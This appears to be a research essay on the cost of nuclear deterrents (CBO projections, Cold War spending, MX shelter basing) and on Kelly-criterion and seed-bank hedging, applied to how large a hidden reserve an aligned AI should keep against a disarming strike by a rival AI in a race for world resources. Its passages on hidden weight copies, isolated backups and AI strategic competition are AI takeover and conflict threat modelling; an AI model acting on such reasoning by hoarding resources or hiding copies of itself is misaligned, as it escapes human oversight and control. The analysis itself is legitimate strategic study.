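A single year's budget can be misleading because states replace their nuclear forces in waves. For several decades the United States developed no new nuclear weapons or delivery systems and maintained its old ones. It is now replacing almost all of them at once.

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. That includes $129 billion for overruns, which CBO adds because similar programmes have usually gone over budget. Without the overruns, nuclear forces take 8.4% of planned defence spending over the decade, peaking at 9.1% in 2031. In 2014, when most of the new programmes were still being planned, they took 3.9%. With the overruns, the ten-year share is between 9% and 10%, or about 0.3% of GDP if US military spending stays at its current share of GDP.

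The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) ten-year projection of nuclear force costs has more than doubled since 2017, when it was $400 billion for 2017 to 2026. In 2023, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* put the total at $756 billion. Part of each increase comes from the projection covering later years, when the military will be buying more. CBO attributes $65 billion of the latest increase to this shift and $93 billion to higher programme costs in the years that the last two projections share.

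The 2025 projection appears to be the latest. CBO makes a new one every odd-numbered budget year, so the next should be for 2027. The government's requests for that year already suggest higher spending. The Pentagon requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, according to Liang (2026) in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. The agency that builds the warheads requested a further $27.4 billion for its weapons work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

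Together that makes $98.8 billion, more than CBO expected even for the peak year of 2031. The two totals may not cover the same things, since CBO counts only part of the cost of bombers as nuclear spending. Congress may also approve less. The House appropriations committee's bill would give the warhead agency $5.7 billion less than it requested. Even if Congress granted the full request, nuclear forces would cost only about 0.3% of GDP. They would also take up less than 7% of the defence budget, because the Pentagon has requested a large increase for everything else too.

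### The Cold War record

The United States once spent a much larger share of its income on nuclear weapons. Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, presents the findings of *Atomic Audit*, a book he edited for the Brookings Institution. He and his co-authors found that the country spent nearly $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996. Schwartz later put this at 29% of all American military spending over the period.

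Building the bombs and warheads accounted for 7% of the cost. Aircraft, missiles, submarines and other means of delivery took 56%, command and intelligence systems took 14%, and defences against nuclear attack took 16%. These shares are of a slightly larger total, $5.8 trillion, which includes future clean-up. For every dollar spent on warheads, about twelve went on delivering them, controlling them and defending against attack. An aligned AI might face a similar split, with copies of its weights costing little compared with the chips, power supplies and secure communications needed to use them after an attack.

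The 29% is uncertain. Many of the army's and navy's ordinary weapons could fire nuclear warheads, and the government kept no separate accounts for the two uses. Schwartz's team counted 15% of the cost of these general-purpose forces as nuclear, which came to $1.2 trillion. Using 20% would have added $400 billion. Schwartz suspected that the true share for the 1950s and 1960s was close to 50%, and called the share the biggest unknown in the study.

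The peak share of GDP can therefore only be a rough estimate. American military spending was around a tenth of GDP in the late 1950s. If nuclear weapons made up 29% of that, their long-run average, they cost about 3% of GDP. If they made up half, which is possible given how many general-purpose weapons were nuclear at the time, they cost 5%. On these assumptions, the peak burden was roughly 15 to 25 times today's.

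That is weaker evidence against the view that deterrents are cheap than it looks, because the United States was buying much more than a deterrent. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, estimated that 720 warheads on 45 submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. He thought 232 could destroy the country, and he allowed for the rest to malfunction or be lost in a Soviet attack. By his reckoning, making the deterrent survivable and reliable roughly tripled its size. The United States already had about six times as many warheads as he was asking for. More than a third of the warheads it built during the Cold War were for battlefield use.

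Schwartz blames much of the excess on how the government made decisions. A separate agency paid for the armed services' warheads, so the services had little reason to ask for fewer. Because the Air Force was building thousands of long-range bombers, its intelligence staff assumed the Soviets would too. In 1974 the defense secretary asked for forces able to destroy 70% of the industry that the Soviet Union would need for its recovery. Planners took this to mean 70% of every factory. Nobody noticed the mistake for years, and it may have added several thousand warheads to the number planners thought they needed.

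A capable AI would probably avoid misreading its orders in this way, and if it paid for its own reserve it would know the full cost. Judging the enemy's strength could be harder. American planners overestimated an opponent even though they knew where its territory was. An aligned AI would be guessing at the strength of a hidden rival, and if it prepared for the worst it could easily build too much.

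### What the budgets leave out

CBO counts only costs that it can tie directly to nuclear forces. It leaves out a share of general military overheads, the clean-up of old production sites, and missile defence. Schwartz's broader count for 1998, which included clean-up, arms control and missile defence, was 14% of national defence funding, whereas CBO's count for 2014 was 3.9%. The gap reflects both real changes in spending and the different definitions. ICAN cites a 2011 estimate that including environmental and health costs, missile defence and similar items would raise the worldwide cost by more than half.

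A more serious omission is spending on the conventional forces that protect a deterrent. A missile submarine is safer if other submarines and ships keep enemy hunters away from it. ICAN started from £10.9 billion of British spending on nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered submarines, then subtracted about £1.3 billion for submarines that carry only conventional weapons, even though one of their jobs is to protect the missile submarines. Schwartz likewise excluded from his 1998 figure what the American navy spent on hunting enemy missile submarines, because nobody knew how much that was.

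A country's total military spending sets an upper limit on the cost of its nuclear deterrent, since it covers both the deterrent and all the forces that could protect it. In 2025 military spending was 3.1% of GDP in the United States and 2.5% worldwide. The deterrent must cost far less than that, because armies do many other things and countries without nuclear weapons have them too. Britain spent 2.4% of GDP on its military and France 2.0%, while Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, spent 2.3%. So a nuclear deterrent needn't make a country's military noticeably more expensive. This comparison makes the deterrent look slightly cheaper than it is, because Germany also relies on American nuclear protection, which appears in the American budget.

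Counting missile defence would also roughly double the American figure, to about 0.6% of GDP. Liang puts the 2027 request for missile defence at $85.8 billion, nearly as much as the request for nuclear forces. But much of this money would replace interceptors that American forces fired during the 2026 war with Iran, and those interceptors were not defending missile silos.

Nuclear programmes also overrun their budgets. The worst recent case is Sentinel, the missile that is to replace the Minuteman III in silos across the western United States. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the programme to cost $78 billion. In 2024 its estimate was $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81% more. CBO left out the latest part of this increase because nobody knew in which years the money would be spent.

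Most of the recent increase came from the silos and launch centres rather than the missile, which suggests that protection can cost more than what it protects. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old Minuteman silos, but *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that it now plans to build 450 new ones. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September 2026 that new cost figures were still not ready.

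Other programmes have gone over budget by less than Sentinel. The navy's estimate for building its new Columbia-class missile submarines rose by 16% in two years, to $146 billion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026) gives the cost of the new air-launched cruise missile programme as at least $18.3 billion, up from about $11 billion in 2016. Even if the entire American nuclear budget of 2025 had overrun by the same percentage as Sentinel, it would have come to only 0.4% of GDP.

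Nuclear budgets also measure only the cost of being able to retaliate, and a hardened reserve has other uses. A few submarines can destroy a country's cities, but they can't restart an economy. If the aligned side expects its rival to ignore threats, it needs a reserve that can, with chips, power stations and the means of making more. The size of that reserve depends on what has to be rebuilt and how quickly, and it can't be estimated from the cost of Trident missiles. The case that reserves are cheap is therefore strongest against a rival that retaliation could hurt.

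### From a share of GDP to a share of investment

The effect of a deterrent on growth depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for. If a government raises the money by taxing luxuries, people buy fewer of them and the economy grows about as fast as before. If the money comes out of investment, the loss is larger than the deterrent's share of GDP suggests, because 0.2% of GDP is 1% of investment in a country that invests a fifth of its GDP.

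If the cost never rose, 1% would be the whole loss. If the cost grew with the economy, the 1% would act as the reserve share, h, and the loss would compound. The table shows this second case over 44 doublings. It assumes that the full cost comes out of investment, and that the rival has no deterrent but otherwise invests the same fraction of its output as the aligned side.

| Burden | Share of GDP | Share of investment | Final share, starting from 99% | Final share, starting from 50% |
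| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear forces, 2025 | 0.2% | 1% | 98.6% | 42.4% |
| US nuclear forces, 2027 request | 0.3% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 38.8% |
| All military spending, world average | 2.5% | 12.5% | 68.6% | 2.2% |
| US nuclear forces, Cold War peak (low estimate) | 3% | 15% | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| US nuclear forces, Cold War peak (high estimate) | 5% | 25% | 4.6% | 0.05% |

At today's American rate of spending, a 99% majority would keep almost all of its share even if the cost compounds. A side that started level would lose about 8 percentage points, which is hard to call cheap. At the Cold War rate, even the 99% majority would lose about half of its share on the low estimate and nearly all of it on the high one. The United States never sustained that rate for anywhere near 44 doublings, but a long race against a frightening rival could push the aligned side toward it.

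These figures may be too low for a human economy. Much of any country's investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines. The same spending could be three or four times larger as a share of net investment, the part that makes the economy bigger. With an h of 4%, the side that started level would finish with about 23%, although the majority would still have nearly 97%.

Multiplying a deterrent's share of output by five to get its share of investment makes sense only for an economy in which people consume most of what they produce. If an AI consumed nothing and put all its output into growth, a deterrent that cost 0.2% of output would take only 0.2% of investment, so the multiplied figures would be too high.

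The experience of nuclear-armed states also can't show whether such a burden compounds. In Robert Solow's standard textbook model of growth, long-run growth comes from better technology and a larger workforce. A permanent 1% cut in investment eventually leaves the economy about half a percent smaller than it would have been, but growing just as fast. If today's economies work roughly like that, a country could maintain a nuclear arsenal for centuries without falling steadily behind. In an economy where machines build more machines without human workers, growth depends directly on how much output is reinvested, so the same 1% cut would put the economy further behind with every doubling.

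## The case that a reserve pays for itself as insurance

A reserve that slows its owner's growth can still be worth keeping, because after a disarming strike it may be all the owner has left. A comparison of growth with and without a reserve leaves out this benefit if it assumes no attacks.

Even ordinary insurance looks like a waste by such a comparison. *Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives the example of a merchant worth $100,000 who sends a ship from St Petersburg to Amsterdam. The merchant gains $4,000 if the ship arrives, but there is a 5% chance of losing it, and replacing it costs $30,000. An insurer offers to cover the ship and the lost profit for $1,800. On average the merchant makes $2,300 from the voyage without insurance and $2,200 with it. But if the merchant repeats the voyage every month, with stakes that stay in proportion to wealth, then in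 the long run wealth grows by about 1.9% a month without insurance and 2.2% with it. A lost ship does more damage than the average profit reflects, because it leaves the merchant with less to invest in every later voyage.

No insurer could cover the aligned side against a disarming strike, because the strike would probably ruin the insurer too. The aligned side therefore has to insure itself by holding some assets back, and the theory of gambling can be used to calculate how many.

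### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking even-money bets. If the wire were never wrong, he would bet everything each time and double his money with every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives him the highest average winnings, but that average comes entirely from cases in which the wire has never been wrong, and these become rarer with each game. If he keeps betting everything, he is certain to go broke eventually.

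Kelly's solution is to bet the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's capital. Because he reinvests his money, each bet multiplies his capital by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add, and over many bets their average approaches its expected value. A gambler who follows this rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. If the wire is wrong 2% of the time, he bets 96% of his capital and holds back 4%.

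An aligned side that fears a surprise attack is in much the same position. In each period, a strike destroys all its working assets with probability p, and otherwise they multiply by G. The reserve earns nothing but keeps its value either way. At the end of each period, the side moves assets between the two so that the reserve is again a share h of the total.

A side that starts the period with 1 unit ends it with (1 − h)G + h if no strike comes and with h if one does. The expected logarithm of its assets is therefore

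(1 − p) log[(1 − h)G + h] + p log h.

If h is zero, the last term is minus infinity, so the criterion rules out full reinvestment however small the risk. The expression is largest where its derivative with respect to h is zero, which means that

p/h = (1 − p)(G − 1) / [G − h(G − 1)],

and solving for h gives

h = pG / (G − 1).

If p is 2% and assets double each period, the best reserve is 4%. This case is identical to the gambler's problem, because an even-money bet also either doubles the stake or loses it. If assets grow by only 10% each period, the best reserve is 22%, because keeping assets idle then forgoes much less growth.

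The formula uses the risk per period, so the best reserve depends on whether the risk builds up with time or with growth. If the risk is fixed at 2% a year and assets double every month, the risk per doubling is only about 0.17%, and the best reserve is about 0.33%. Faster growth would then justify a smaller reserve. But a rival that builds faster may also find more opportunities to attack, so the risk per doubling might not fall at all.

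If no strike comes, a side that keeps the best reserve multiplies its assets by (1 − p)G each period, while one that reinvests everything multiplies them by G. After n periods, the reserve holder has (1 − p)^n times as much as the full investor. If p is 2% per period, that is 41% as much after 44 periods.

The full investor's chance of never having been struck is also (1 − p)^n. So the reserve holder has 41% as much as the full investor in the 41% of cases where the full investor has never been struck, and in the other 59% the full investor has nothing. The full investor is still about 2.4 times as rich on average, for the same reason that betting everything gives Kelly's gambler the highest average winnings.

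Under the pessimist's formula, the owner of a 4% reserve would end up with about 30% of the full investor's assets instead of 41%. The formula gives a lower figure because its owner tops up the reserve continuously, whereas the owner here does so only once per doubling, after the reserve has shrunk to about 2% of the total.

### Seeds that stay in the ground

Desert plants face a similar choice. An annual plant dies within the year, so its line survives only through its seeds. A seed that germinates may produce many more, or none if the rains fail. A seed that stays dormant is safe from that year's drought but may rot. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of seeds should germinate to maximize the population's long-run growth, given how often good and bad years come and how well dormant seeds survive.

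If the reserve decays, keeping only a fraction v of its value each period, the best share becomes h = pG / (G − v). At a 2% risk per doubling, an owner whose stored chips lost half their value with each doubling should hold 2.7% instead of 4%. Its assets would grow as fast in quiet times as they would without decay, but a strike would leave it with 1.3% of them instead of 4%.

Real plants behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Bet hedging seed banks*, from the University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory on Tumamoc Hill, reports from 21 years of data on annual plants that rainfall drives the year-to-year variation in how many seeds they produce. Species more sensitive to rainfall germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds.

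In 2014 the ecologists Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable made a more direct test. They used long-term field records to build population models of 12 Sonoran Desert species, calculated the germination fraction that no competing strategy could beat for each, and compared it with the fraction that actually germinated. Delayed germination worked as a hedge for all 12 species. But the predicted fractions matched the real ones well only when the models included crowding, meaning that each plant's success depends on how many others are growing. Kelly's formula leaves out crowding, which could matter a great deal in a race for shares of the world.

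Other organisms may hedge in the same way. In *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, Tal and Tran (2020) mention bacteria that survive antibiotics and squirrels that hoard nuts for winters of uncertain length. Tal and Tran also warn that hedging is hard to identify in the wild, because a population can look as if it is hedging when its members just have different genes.

Natural selection set the plants' dormant fractions over a great many droughts, but an aligned AI would have to estimate p without any record of disarming strikes by AIs. Even the plants' fractions can become outdated if the odds of drought change. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes newer research on how shifting rainfall changes the best germination strategy for desert annuals.

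### Recovering from a strike and preventing one

A reserve can help its owner regrow after a strike, and it can also deter a rival from striking at all. Economists call the first benefit self-insurance and the second self-protection, and an asset that is good for one may be useless for the other. A secret warehouse of chips can restart an economy, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. A stock of chips that the rival knows about but can't find might do some of both, because the rival gains less from attacking someone who will recover.

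Deterrence is worth more when it works, because it leaves the aligned side with everything it had. Suppose a strike would permanently reduce the aligned side's share to zero, and a reserve affects only the chance of avoiding a strike during the race. The expected final share is then that chance multiplied by the share the side would have at the end if no strike occurred.

By the pessimist's arithmetic, a constant 5% reserve over 44 doublings reduces a 99% share to 95.6%. The reserve therefore raises the expected final share if it multiplies the chance of survival by more than 99/95.6, or about 1.036. If the majority had a 90% chance of surviving without a reserve, the reserve would need to raise that to a little over 93%, cutting the risk by an average of less than a tenth of a percentage point per doubling. The reserve is worth having unless it deters almost nothing or the majority already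 has a better than 96.5% chance of surviving without it.

For a side that starts level, the same reserve reduces its final share from 50% to 17.9%, so the reserve is worth holding only if it multiplies the side's chance of survival by at least 2.8. A side with a 30% chance of surviving without the reserve would need the reserve to raise that to 84%. If the chance without it is already above about 36%, even guaranteed survival would not be worth the lost growth.

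A constant reserve of 1% would be much easier to justify. The level side would need to improve its chance of survival by only about 18% in relative terms, and the majority by less than half of 1%. So for a side without a big lead, whether deterrence is worthwhile depends mostly on whether 1% is enough to deter.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson was the best-known critic of Kelly's rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though* (1979), he conceded that someone who follows the rule for long enough will almost certainly beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But he didn't think this was a reason to follow it. A strategy that usually comes out ahead can still do badly, and people differ in how much that bothers them. In a later essay, *The backward art of investing money*, he wrote that only people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth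 should aim for the highest long-run growth rate. For such a person, each doubling of wealth is worth as much as the last.

Kelly insisted that his choice of the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. That is true of his theorem about who ends up ahead, but the theorem gives someone a reason to act only if they care about ending up ahead, so Samuelson's argument seems stronger.

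In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) mostly agrees with Samuelson on the theory but defends Kelly betting in practice. In a simulation he describes, investors start with $1,000 and make 700 bets that return an average of $1.14 per dollar. Over 1,000 runs, Kelly bettors typically finished with about $17,000, but the unluckiest was left with $18. Investors who bet half as much typically finished with about $8,000, and the worst result was $145. Many professionals prefer "half Kelly" for this reason.

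Half Kelly would be too cautious for an aligned AI. Where Kelly's rule would have it invest 96%, half Kelly would have it invest 48% and hold the other 52% in reserve. After a rival that reinvested everything had doubled 44 times, a majority that started with 99% of the total and followed half Kelly would have less than 0.02% of it, even if nobody had attacked.

A better reply to Samuelson is that the aligned side wants a large share of the world's resources, and a share can't exceed 100%. A side that already has 99% can gain at most one percentage point by growing faster, but it could lose everything in a strike. It therefore has good reason to insure itself, even if it values every galaxy equally and isn't especially averse to risk. Samuelson's objection still has force for a side with half the total or less, which has much more to gain from growth.

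Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, found that Kelly's rule is only sometimes best for investors who care about their share of total wealth. If the other investor takes slightly more risk than Kelly recommends, a majority investor should do the same, while a minority investor should take slightly less than Kelly recommends. The majority investor protects a lead by staying close to the rival's portfolio, so that luck affects both of them alike. This is a form of strategy-stealing, and it works because the two investors choose between the same two assets and share the same luck. A disarming strike, however, hits only one side, and copying a rival that reinvests everything gives no protection against it unless the rival runs a similar risk.

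### A race of limited length

Kelly's guarantee is only that the gambler will get ahead eventually. He admitted that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right choice would depend on how the gambler compared being broke with having a fortune. At a risk of 2% per doubling, a strike comes once in 50 doublings on average. The race lasts only 44 doublings, but the chance of at least one strike in that time is still 59%. If the risk were 0.1% per doubling, the chance would be only 4%, and the side that kept a reserve would almost always finish slightly behind the one that didn't.

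Kelly's rule does better over short periods than this suggests. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios for Jump Diffusions* (2018) recounts a 1980 study by Bell and Cover of two investors who each want only to be richer than the other after a single period. In equilibrium, each investor first swaps a starting dollar for a random amount between zero and two dollars, then follows Kelly's rule. Without the swap, an investor who holds no reserve could beat one who does 98% of the time by a margin of just 2%. When the starting amounts are random, such a small margin rarely decides who finishes richer.

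Tal and Tran extend this result to competing lineages of organisms, where a lineage wins by outgrowing its rival without first going extinct. If the risk of extinction is low, Kelly's strategy is the only symmetric equilibrium in which nobody randomises between strategies, however many generations the contest lasts. But the competitors again face the same weather, and they start at random sizes, which the two sides in a race between AIs would not do.

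Neither result fits the aligned side's situation closely. The aligned side doesn't need to finish ahead of a hypothetical side that is identical except that it kept no reserve. If the risk is 0.1% per doubling, the best reserve is 0.2%, and a 99% majority that held it and was never struck would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of its share. That loss is small even if the reserve turns out to be unnecessary 96% of the time.

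### A rival that keeps growing while its victim recovers

Unlike Kelly's gambler, a side in a race can't take as long as it likes to recover from a loss. With a 4% reserve, a strike leaves the aligned side with a twenty-fifth of its assets, and it needs about 4.6 doublings to recover. In that time, a rival that reinvests everything grows about 25-fold. Each strike therefore divides the ratio of aligned to rival assets by 25, and the aligned side never makes up the difference unless something slows the rival down.

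The table shows how this affects the aligned side's share over 44 doublings, assuming a 4% reserve, a 2% risk of a strike in each doubling, and a rival that nobody strikes.

| Number of strikes | Probability | Final share, starting from 99% | Final share, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.1% | 97.6% | 29.1% |
| One | 36.9% | 45.4% | 0.8% |
| Two | 16.2% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| Three or more | 5.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |
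| Average with the reserve | | 57.1% | 12.3% |
| Average without a reserve | | 40.7% | 20.6% |

A reserve benefits the majority even though its rival never stops growing. With a lead of 99 to 1, the majority can absorb one strike and still be roughly equal to its rival, so the reserve raises its expected share from 41% to 57%. The reserve that maximises this share is only slightly above 4%. Kelly's formula gives nearly the right answer here, even though it leaves out the rival.

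For a side that starts level, the reserve lowers the expected share from 21% to 12%. One strike leaves this side outnumbered by more than 50 to 1, and the little it can regrow doesn't make up for the growth it gave up in the cases where nobody attacked. If it cares only about its expected share, it does best with no reserve for regrowth. It might still want a deterrent, if one took few enough resources.

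The majority also doesn't need to know the risk very precisely. If the true risk were 0.2% per doubling, a tenth of what it had assumed, the 4% reserve would be too large but would still raise its expected share from 90.7% to 93.0%. At 0.02%, the reserve would lower the share from 98.1% to 97.1%. Overestimating the risk a hundredfold would therefore lower the majority's expected share by about one percentage point, whereas keeping no reserve when the risk was 2% would lower it by 16.

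These figures are based on the assumption that strikes are independent, so the aligned side is no more likely to be struck again while it rebuilds. But a rival that had just destroyed most of its opponent's assets might well hunt for the rest. New factories and power stations would be hard to hide, and the aligned side would have far less to defend them with. A reserve meant for regrowth may therefore also have to include the means to hold off the rival in the meantime.

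## Whether the reserve must grow as the rival grows

A reserve of fixed size costs its owner once, while one that must stay a constant fraction of its owner's assets costs more with every doubling. Many reserves would fall between these two cases. Suppose the bill for the reserve starts at 5% of the aligned side's output and doubles once for every two doublings of the rival. Output grows faster than the bill, so the bill takes a shrinking share of it. However long the race lasts, the ratio of aligned to rival assets falls by only 10% in total, and an aligned side that started level ends with 47% of the two sides' combined assets. The aligned side can therefore afford a reserve that grows forever, as long as the reserve grows more slowly than the side itself.

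### Why a fixed reserve might be enough

A deterrent may need to do only a fixed amount of damage. If the prospect of losing ten cities is enough to put an attacker off, further growth in the attacker's economy doesn't matter much.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, describes the standard view of nuclear theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis in Luisa Rodriguez's interview with him and Nikita Lalwani for 80,000 Hours. In this view, a contest between nuclear states depends less on which has more weapons or money than on which is willing to run the greater risk. He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia over things Russia cares about deeply.

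China is probably the best example of a fixed reserve. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and for decades kept a few hundred warheads at most, while the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands. Its leaders seem to have thought that the threat of a handful of warheads landing on enemy cities was enough to deter an attack.

China's leaders may have changed their minds about keeping a small arsenal. China now has around 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, and most of the increase is recent. This is evidence that a reserve can't stay the same size forever, but it doesn't show that a reserve must grow in proportion to the rival's strength. China kept its arsenal small when its two rivals' arsenals were at their largest, and expanded it after both had cut theirs by more than four fifths, so it can't have been trying to match their numbers.

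A likelier reason is that better sensors, more accurate missiles and American missile defences had made a small force easier to wipe out. China may also want more than a bare deterrent, for instance to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. If the first explanation is right, the size of a reserve depends on how well the rival can find and destroy it. That ability may improve as the rival grows, but not necessarily at the same rate.

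### How a fixed reserve falls behind

A nuclear deterrent mostly threatens people, and a country's population doesn't double when its economy does. But an unaligned AI might care only about its factories and chips, which grow with its economy. Suppose the aligned side could destroy half of its rival's assets in retaliation. After the rival has doubled its assets ten times and spread them to new sites, the same retaliation would destroy about one part in two thousand, which the rival could replace almost at once.

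Even losing half of what it owns might not deter an AI for long, since it would need only one doubling to recover. A reply in the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an agent that can rebuild easily and cares mainly about the distant future needs a smaller military lead before it is willing to strike. Deterring such an agent would mean threatening a large fraction of whatever it owned at the time.

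A reserve for rebuilding has the same problem. Ten units in a vault are a decent start against a rival with 100, but not against one with 102,400.

Better defences could also make a fixed deterrent useless, although the economics of missile defence currently favour the side with the missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18. It would need that many because the interceptors have to cover the whole planet to stop a missile launched from one site. But defences can be combined with a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of a force of 1,000 warheads and defences stopped 95% of the rest, only two or three would get through, compared with 50 if either worked alone.

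Parts of an AI's reserve would also go out of date, chips fastest. A stored chip can do as many calculations as it could when it was new, but it makes up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as factories make more and better ones. If stored assets lose half their value with each doubling, their owner loses that value as well as the returns the assets could have earned. Keeping 5% of total assets in such a reserve slows growth as much as keeping 10% in one that holds its value. After 44 doublings, a side that started level with its rival and kept 5% in reserve would have 4.5% of the combined total, instead of the 17.9% it would have if the reserve held its value.

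This matters only if the reserve has to keep up with the rest of the world. An owner who needs a fixed amount of computing power, perhaps enough to run one copy of the AI that would direct the rebuilding, gains from progress in chips because each replacement set costs less than the last.

A shelter's concrete lasts for decades, but the shelter becomes obsolete when the weapons aimed at it improve. Its owner may then have to dig deeper or build somewhere else, which can cost as much as building the original shelter.

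Software is much cheaper to keep current. Updating the weights in a thousand hidden copies of an AI model costs little more than sending one file a thousand times. But an update needs a connection, which can reveal where a copy is or let an attacker in. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that states can protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks. Somebody would have to carry updates into a reserve isolated this way. Delaney also suggests that China might slip malicious code into American AI training runs. If a rival did this to the aligned side, a routine update would copy the code into every backup, so it might be wise to leave some copies out of date on purpose.

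### The cost-exchange ratio

Military planners compare what a defender pays to keep one more missile, chip or other unit intact with what the attacker pays to destroy it. The cost-exchange ratio, x, is the first figure divided by the second. If x is 3, the defender must spend $3 to offset each $1 the attacker spends.

This ratio and the relative size of the two sides determine whether the aligned side can afford its reserve. As before, A and R are the aligned side's and the rival's total assets, and working assets earn a return r. Suppose the rival spends a fraction s of its output on ways to attack, which comes to srR a year. The aligned side must spend x times as much to cancel this out. As a fraction of its own output, rA, it must spend

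h = xsR / A.

The aligned side then grows at the rate (1 − h)r and the rival at (1 − s)r. So the aligned side's share rises if h is less than s, which is the case whenever

A / R > x.

The aligned side can keep its share as long as its lead is larger than the cost-exchange ratio. The fraction s drops out of this condition and affects only how fast the shares change. A side with a lead of 99 to 1 could spend up to $99 on defense for every $1 its rival spent on attack, while a side that started level could spend only up to $1.

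An aligned side that starts level with its rival in output would fail quickly if x is high. If x is 3 and the rival spends 5% of its output on attack, the aligned side must spend 15% of its own at first. This slows its growth, so the required spending is a larger fraction of its output the next year. By the time the rival has doubled about ten times, the required spending equals the aligned side's entire output, and its share of the total has fallen to 13%. If the aligned side instead started with 99% of total output, the same x and rate of attack spending would require only a tiny fraction of its output, and its share would rise.

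The formula assumes that the rival must give up some growth to build its attack, but it might not have to. For example, an AI that gets better at analysing satellite images for farmers also gets better at finding hidden bunkers. In the worst case for the aligned side, the rival gets all of its ability to attack from ordinary growth, while the aligned side must still devote as much to countering it as in the last example. An aligned side that is level with its rival would then be ruined at about the same point as before, but one with a 99% majority would still have 98.95% of the total after 44 doublings.

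The majority does so well because its reserve grows with the rival, which is small. The pessimist instead sets the reserve as a fraction of the aligned side's own assets, which makes it far larger when that side has 99 times as much as its rival. That could still be the right size for a reserve meant for rebuilding, since what a side needs after a strike depends partly on how much it had before.

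### Hiding missiles in the desert

The United States nearly entered a contest of this kind in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. In the 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to hit American missiles in their silos. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that the Soviet Union would probably be able to destroy more than 90% of the 1,054 American land-based missiles by the early to mid-1980s.

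President Carter's final plan for a new missile, the MX, would have hidden 200 missiles among some 4,600 concrete shelters, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. Each missile would have had its own track with 23 shelters. Time's *Or, how the Pentagon plans to protect its nuclear missiles* describes a giant transporter that would drive from shelter to shelter and stop at each one long enough to unload a missile, whether or not it was unloading one. A second vehicle would cover it so that Soviet satellites couldn't see the difference.

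An attacker who doesn't know which of a missile's 23 shelters holds it has to aim at all of them. If every warhead reliably destroyed one shelter, 2,300 warheads would destroy about half of the 200 missiles and 4,600 would destroy all of them. If the Soviets went from 2,300 warheads to 4,600, the Americans would need another 4,600 shelters for 100 missiles to survive. The number of shelters has to grow in proportion to the number of enemy warheads, as the case for a proportional reserve predicts.

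*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, identified five feasible ways of basing the missile, all with serious drawbacks. In the chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, the agency warned that the United States could not stop building shelters until the shelters outnumbered the Soviet warheads threatening them. The Soviets might find it hard to stop adding warheads unless they could see that the Americans had stopped building, and they could demand major concessions in return for agreeing to a limit.

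The estimated cost depended on what the Soviets did. The Air Force expected to pay about $33 billion, or at least $56 billion with inflation included, according to *The MX Weapon System*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. A year later, in 1981, GAO told Congress that nobody could yet predict how many missiles and shelters the country would end up with, or what they would cost.

Soule and Davison tried to work out how the cost of having 1,000 American warheads survive an attack would change with the number of Soviet warheads. They assumed a somewhat larger system than Carter's, starting with 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters. The last column of the table divides the change in cost by the change in the number of Soviet warheads.

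| Soviet response | Soviet warheads | Cost of 1,000 surviving US warheads (1980 dollars) | Change in US cost per Soviet warhead added or removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts lower treaty limits | 3,900 | $27 billion | $3.9 million |
| None | 5,928 | $35 billion | – |
| Adds as many warheads as the proposed treaty allows | 8,200 | $41 billion | $2.6 million |
| Builds more missiles | 9,100 | $45 billion | $3.2 million |
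| Fits more, smaller warheads to each missile | 15,000 | $48 billion | $1.4 million |
| Builds more missiles and fits more warheads to each | 23,000 | $63 billion | $1.6 million |

Nearly four times as many Soviet warheads would have raised the American cost by only 80%. That looks like the intermediate case, in which the reserve grows more slowly than the rival, but much of the original $35 billion was a fixed cost. Soule and Davison found that even 500 surviving warheads would have cost $31 billion. In a longer race, the fixed cost would become negligible, and the total would rise almost in proportion to the Soviet force.

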